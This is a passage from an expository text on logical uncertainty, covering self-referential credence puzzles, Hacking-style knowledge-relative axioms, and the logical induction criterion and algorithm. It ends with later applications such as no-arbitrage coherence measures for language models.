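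Mistakes about knowledge still do harm. The bettor who is certain of 139 expects to win $2.40 by answering immediately, so he sees a cost to checking and no benefit. Good's theorem gives him no reason to look for his error.

An agent can also be unsure whether it knows something. Suppose it has proved A, but has a credence of only 0.95 that the proof gives it knowledge. The second axiom requires it to be certain of A. These credences are consistent, because the agent can assign the remaining 0.05 to "A is true, but I don't know it". But if it is certain of A, it should bet its house on A to win a penny, even though it thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that it doesn't know A. Standard Bayesians face a similar question about evidence. *Evidence* considers the view that people should always be certain what their evidence supports, and links the value of evidence to a condition called Trust.

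Reasoning about one's own knowledge can seem to produce a contradiction, as David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960. A simple version uses the sentence K, "I do not know K." If I know K, then K is true, so I don't know it, which is a contradiction. Therefore I don't know K, and since that is what K means, K is true. But I have apparently just proved K, so I seem to know it.

Hacking's narrow sense of "know" helps someone who has never gone through this argument, but not someone who has, unless a person can follow a valid argument from things they know and still not know the conclusion. The credence causes less trouble, because the axioms can require an agent to be certain of K without requiring it to know K, just as they can for the last line of a long proof. They require this certainty if the agent knows what K means, knows that whatever it knows is true, and knows the elementary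 logical facts involved.

### A sentence about its own credence

A different sentence can give an agent a reason to change its credence in that sentence, whatever the credence is. Let S be "my credence in S is below 1/2", and suppose the agent always knows exactly what its credences are and reasons perfectly. If its credence in S is below 1/2, it knows that S is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 1/2 or above, it knows that S is false, so its credence should be 0.

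The problem would remain even if we banned sentences that refer to themselves. Suppose a brain scanner will turn on a lamp if and only if Alice's credence that the lamp will be on is below 1/2. If Alice knows how the scanner works and what her exact credence is, she faces the same problem.

The knowledge-relative axioms don't prevent this. For ordinary statements, credences of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood always satisfy them. But a credence of 1 in S makes S false, and a credence of 0 makes it true. If the agent knows its exact credence, what S means, and some elementary logic, any credence it adopts will violate the axioms.

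A bounded agent can avoid the problem because it doesn't have to know its credences exactly. Suppose that its credence in "my credence in S is below 1/2" is 1 when its actual credence in S is 0.49, and falls steadily to 0 as its actual credence rises to 0.51. When its actual credence in S is 0.5, its credence in that statement is also 0.5, so it has no reason to change either one. With perfect self-knowledge, the credence in the statement would jump from 1 to 0, and the two credences would never match. An agent that hasn't noticed what S means also avoids the problem, but only until it thinks about S.

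In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that an agent with coherent credences can have almost perfect knowledge of them. If the agent's credence in a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does. Suppose S says that the agent's credence in S is below 1/2. That credence must then be exactly 1/2. If it were lower, the agent would be certain that it was lower, and so certain of S, which is a contradiction. If it were higher, the agent would be certain that S was false, which is also a contradiction. The agent can be certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower limits around 1/2, but not that it is exactly 1/2. Logical induction also settles near 1/2 for sentences like S. Christiano's agent, however, is logically omniscient, and the proof shows that its credences exist without giving a way to compute them.

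In the same year, the philosopher Michael Caie drew a more radical conclusion, that incoherent credences are sometimes more accurate than any coherent ones. This can be shown with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in S and 1 in not-S. S is true only if the credence in S is below 1/2, so S is false and the score is 0.25. The best coherent credences are 1/2 in each, which score 0.5. Elga and Rayo list Caie's paper among earlier work that drops the usual coherence requirements.

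The usual accuracy theorem still applies to the incoherent pair. Credences of 0.25 in S and 0.75 in not-S are more accurate whether S is true or false. If S stayed false, switching to them would improve the score from 0.25 to 0.125. But switching would make S true and worsen the score to 1.125. The theorem compares credences while keeping the facts fixed, which is reasonable for the weather or a digit of π but not for S.

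This advantage remains even with less precise control over one's credences. Someone who can set their credences to within 0.01 could aim for 0.51 in S, stay certain of not-S and score at most about 0.27. But such credences are open to a Dutch book. With a credence of 1/2 in S and 1 in not-S, the person considers $1.50 a fair price for two tickets, only one of which can pay $1. So the betting and accuracy arguments, which agree about the digits of π, conflict over S. The restated axioms support the betting argument's conclusion, because they require anyone who knows that exactly one of S and not-S is true to have credences in them that add up to 1. A defender of those axioms can reply that the incoherent person gains accuracy by controlling whether S is true, and that credences should respond to the facts rather than determine them.

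## Does any worked-out theory meet the demands?

The knowledge-relative axioms limit credences only through what a person already knows, so they give almost no guidance to someone who has just heard of a conjecture. *Logical Induction* makes this criticism of Hacking's approach, which relaxes the rule about an entailment until somebody proves it but doesn't specify what credences to have in the meantime.

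The most fully developed alternative comes from Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They follow credences over an endless series of days, rather than testing them for coherence on a single day, and ask whether an opponent with limited computing power could keep making money from them forever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents a short version of the theory.

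### Proofs, prices and traders

The reasoner has access to a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence in that sentence. The price of "1 + 1 + … + 1 is even", with a long row of ones, may stay at $0.50 until the reasoner counts the ones.

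The opponents are traders, which are programs that read the prices so far and place orders to buy and sell. A trader's running time on day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so if it buys at 49.9 cents and sells at 50, it must taper off in between. A trader doesn't need to determine which sentences are true. For example, it might compare the prices of A and "not-not-A", buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

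To value a trader's holdings, we look at the worlds that are still open. These are the assignments of truth values that treat "not", "and" and "or" correctly and make every published theorem true. (Pettigrew's open assignments are similar, but they don't have to treat even these words correctly.) Let Tᵢ(A) be the number of shares in A that the trader buys on day i, counting sales as negative, and let Pᵢ(A) be the price. In an open world W, the trader's total gain by day n is

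Σ Tᵢ(A) × (W(A) − Pᵢ(A)),

where the sum covers every sentence A and every day i up to n. A trader exploits the prices if these totals, across all days and all the worlds open on each day, never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. Prices that meet it form a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day without limit.

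Valuing shares in this way works even if a bet on mathematics never pays out. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B can be proved. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" appears on the list, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every open world.

### Limited losses instead of none

The logical induction criterion allows sure losses as long as they don't add up without limit, whereas in the usual Dutch book argument a single sure loss is enough to show that a set of credences is irrational.

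Some losing bets are tolerable because some opponents know more than the bettor. Suppose someone knows two sides of a right-angled triangle and bets on the length of the third against an opponent who has already calculated it. We could call the bettor irrational, since the known sides determine the answer, or we could say, as Hacking would, that the opponent has inside information. Some supporters of logical induction think there is no principled line between the two descriptions. A bettor who keeps losing to someone should eventually stop taking their bets, whether that person has a faster computer or has been peeking at a coin hidden in an opaque box. The bettor can easily avoid some losing bets from the start, because they already know the relevant logic, but has to learn to avoid the others.

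This also deals with Eells's complaint that Hacking excuses people who don't know they are incoherent. Under the logical induction criterion, the opponent can use any reasoning that can be computed efficiently. If a bettor has credences of 0.6 in "odd" and 0.6 in "even", a very simple trader can sell the bettor one share of each for a total of $1.20, owe only $1, and repeat this with the next digit. Being unaware of the mistake therefore excuses the bettor only temporarily.

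However, a limit on total losses may be too high to be useful, since someone could lose a house on the first bet without exceeding it.

### Setting prices against a growing list of traders

*Logical Induction* proves that a program can meet the criterion for any deductive process. Each day, the program does the following:

1. It adds a trader to its list. The full list contains every program paired with every polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit places no orders that day. Every efficiently computable trader therefore joins eventually.
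2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any order that could take a copy over budget in some open world.
3. It combines the copies into one large trading firm. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders for day n would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

Such prices always exist because the orders are continuous. A rule that raises the price of whatever the firm is buying and lowers the price of whatever it is selling must leave at least one set of prices unchanged, by a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer. At those prices the firm buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't profit. The program tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

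Suppose there are just two traders and one sentence. At a price of p, the first trader orders 0.6 − p shares, which means selling if p is above 0.6, and the second orders 0.2 − p. The first has twice the second's weight, so the firm's orders cancel out when 2(0.6 − p) + (0.2 − p) = 0, at a price of about 0.47, the weighted average of 0.6 and 0.2. A trader that keeps losing runs down its budgets and has less and less effect on the average.

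The firm's gains are at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, so they never exceed $1. Its losses from the budgeted copies total at most $2. If any one copy could gain without limit, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of those gains, and its own gains would eventually exceed $1. So no trader can exploit the prices.

The same figures imply that the protection is weak. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can win at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars once it has joined. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $1, that limit is about $6.3 million. A program sophisticated enough to be interesting would probably come much later in the list, where the limit for the same budget is far higher.

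### What follows from the criterion

The paper derives many results from this one condition. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit the prices if the result were false. In the table, Pₙ is a sentence's price on day n, P∞ is the limit of that price as n grows, and an arrow means that the difference between the two sides approaches zero as n grows.

| Result | In symbols | A trade that would exploit a failure |
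|---|---|---|
| Every price settles down | Pₙ(A) → P∞(A) | If the price keeps swinging, buy below 40 cents, sell above 60 and repeat |
| The final prices are coherent | P∞(A or B) = P∞(A) + P∞(B), if it is a theorem that A and B exclude each other | Each day, buy the cheaper side of the equation and sell the dearer side |
| Provable patterns get high prices in time | Pₙ(Aₙ) → 1, for any efficiently generated list of theorems A₁, A₂, … | Buy Aₙ when it costs under 99 cents, wait for the proof and repeat |
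| Digits that look random get their frequency | Pₙ(Aₙ) → 0.1, if Aₙ says that a certain remote digit of π is 7 | Buy at 5 cents, since about one share in ten will pay $1 |
| Sentences about their own price settle near the threshold | Pₙ(Sₙ) → p, if Sₙ says "my price on day n is below p" | Buy when the price is clearly below p and sell when it is clearly above |

Coherence in the limit is not very impressive by itself. Using an observation of Solomon Feferman's, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* defines a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic and gives every sentence in it probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0. A program can approximate these values in the limit. But this means being certain about sentences that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If the price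 sank towards 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would end up with infinitely many shares, and there would always be an open world in which each of them was worth $1.

The statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent is a sentence of this kind, so a logical inductor never becomes certain of it. It therefore breaks Gaifman's condition that enough instances should make a generalisation certain. Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that it had to fail at least one of the theorem's conditions. But a logical inductor does become confident of consistency in a limited form. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of up to f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" is close to $1 once n is large.

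The result about provable patterns is the most surprising. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but arithmetic can't prove this in general. Running the program on any one input proves that case, but may take millions of years. Even so, for large enough n, the price of the claim about the nth input is close to $1 by day n. The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced correct mathematics without proofs. After enough of the claims turned out to be right, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he had no hope of proving. Likewise, if arithmetic proves for each input that exactly one of the three outputs is correct, the prices of the three possible outputs for the nth input add up to nearly $1 on day n, long before anyone knows which is correct.

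This gives an unusual answer to the question of how much logic to require. If an efficient program can list pairs in which Aₙ entails Bₙ, then any amount by which the price of Aₙ exceeds the price of Bₙ on day n must shrink toward zero as n grows, however hard the entailments are to prove. On any particular day, though, the price may drop a little at each step of a long proof, so a series of easy steps doesn't force certainty about the conclusion.

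The result about digits assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite series of the chosen digits in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. Nobody has proved this for π. The theory deals with the choice of comparison class by counting every class that an efficient trader can identify. If the digits in some recognisable set of places were mostly odd, a trader would bet on odd digits there and the prices would adjust. But the result is about the long run, so it doesn't give a price for the googolth digit alone.

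Good credences can also look bad for a long time. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster say that the same remote digit of π is even. Someone who can't predict the digit should have a credence of 0.5 in each sentence. If the cluster of a billion turns out to be true, at least nine-tenths of all the sentences so far will be true, and the credences will seem far too low. A stronger version of the theorem still gives 0.5 here if the digits are hard to predict.

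Logical inductors also come close to trusting their own future probabilities, as Skyrms's version of Good's theorem requires. For any efficiently generated list of sentences, the gap between the probability the reasoner gives the nth sentence on day n and the probability it then expects to give that sentence later shrinks toward zero as n grows. So in the long run, the reasoner doesn't keep assigning low probabilities that it expects to rise.

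### What logical induction gives up

None of these results applies to a particular day. If every price a logical inductor sets on day 23 is changed to zero, it is still a logical inductor. The same is true for changes on any finite number of days, and a human life contains only finitely many.

The knowledge-relative axioms have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to logical induction. Suppose that, for each remote digit of π, one bettor has a credence of 0.6 in "odd" and 0.6 in "even", while another has a credence of 0.9 in "7". The axioms rule out the first bettor's credences immediately but never rule out the second's. Logical induction allows both at first but eventually rules out both, assuming the digits are as unpredictable as they look. Lopez-Wild instead keeps the standard axioms at every moment and ignores limits on time.

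A logical inductor responds to a new theorem by searching for new prices rather than by conditionalising. The theorem rules out some worlds, which changes how much the budgeted traders can spend, and the program then looks for prices that suit their new orders. Prices can also move on a day with no relevant theorem because a new trader has joined. Since it doesn't conditionalise, a logical inductor can recover from unjustified certainty, unlike the mathematician who read Kempe's proof. It can't recover if the deductive process publishes a falsehood, because published theorems stay on the list. If arithmetic later refuted the falsehood, every world would be ruled out.

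Conditional prices can be strange at first. A reasoner that hasn't yet learned how "and" works in a particular case might price "A and B" at 0.12 but B at only 0.01. The usual formula would make the probability of A given B 1,200 per cent, so the paper caps it at 1. Even so, the prices conditional on B form a logical inductor for arithmetic with B added as an axiom. This doesn't help the computer scientist who wants to reason from the refuted 3SUM hypothesis, because the paper's definition gives everything a probability of 1 once the price of the condition is 0. The paper says it is unclear how the theory bears on such suppositions or on the problem of old evidence.

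We also can't calculate in general how long to wait for a good price. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the sentence and one for a margin and a later day on which the price was more than that margin below $1. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its final price is below $1, so only the second succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which no algorithm can do.

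The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Only the traders are required to be efficient. The program that sets the prices has to check every relevant assignment of truth values and try price lists until one works. The authors say the algorithm isn't meant for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting observations, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods that combine the advice of many predictors.

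Savage wanted a theory that allows for the time and effort that thinking takes, and logical induction does not do this. A logical inductor does not decide what to think about. Watson couldn't direct it at Moriarty's problem, let alone use it to decide whether reading the note was worth the effort. In the discussion below Yuan's article, Corfield objected that this leaves out one of the most interesting questions, which is what gives mathematicians reasonable degrees of belief in conjectures. Corfield thought much of the answer was their ability to spot analogies.

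Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that logical inductors do learn from some analogies. If an efficient program can write two lists of sentences whose truth values usually match, the prices in one list come to reflect the prices in the other. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many real analogies can be written as matching lists. Benson-Tilsen added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow a procedure that can run in polynomial time, some trader on the inductor's list uses it. That is probably true, but it leaves the procedure unspecified.

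### Later uses of the idea

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a case in which these credences might matter. In a game between programs that can read each other's code, FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A version with limited computing time cooperates only if it finds the proof in time, so strong evidence short of a proof makes no difference. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements that such a program has neither proved nor refuted.

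Predictors that have to predict themselves face the same circularity as a market whose prices depend on trades that depend on the prices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with this for agents learning alongside other agents. It uses an oracle that answers questions about a predictor whose forecasts depend on those answers. The paper proves that there is an oracle and a predictor for which the answers agree with the forecasts the predictor would make using them. The proof again relies on a fixed point, but the forecasts are about sequences of data rather than unproved sentences.

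*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) takes a related but more practical approach, using bets to measure how coherent a language model is. It takes a finite set of sentences whose logical relations are known and treats the model's probability of answering "yes" to each as a price. A trader may buy and sell up to one share in total, and the model's exploitability is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Suppose a model gives "snow" 0.5 and "rain or snow" 0.1. A trader can sell half a share in "snow" for 25 cents and buy half a share in "rain or snow" for 5 cents. A share in "rain or snow" can't be worth less than a share in "snow", so the trader is sure to make at least 20 cents. No other trade guarantees more, so the exploitability is 0.2. This is Schervish and colleagues' neutral rate of incoherence. It is also the smallest change that would make the model coherent, since moving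 each credence by 0.2, to 0.3, is enough.

The definition also requires the model's probability for a sentence to stay the same when someone translates the sentence, rewords it or adds irrelevant text. If a model gives a sentence 0.7 in English and 0.4 in French, a trader can buy half a share at the French price and sell half at the English price for a sure profit of 15 cents. The paper defines versions that consider only limited classes of traders, as logical induction does.

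Unlike the long-run criterion, this test gives a number that can be computed now. But it works only where the tester already knows the logical relations. It also can't detect a model that is certain of a consistent set of falsehoods, because no trade against that model makes a sure profit. A logical inductor can't remain certain of falsehoods that arithmetic refutes, because the deductive process eventually outputs the refutations.
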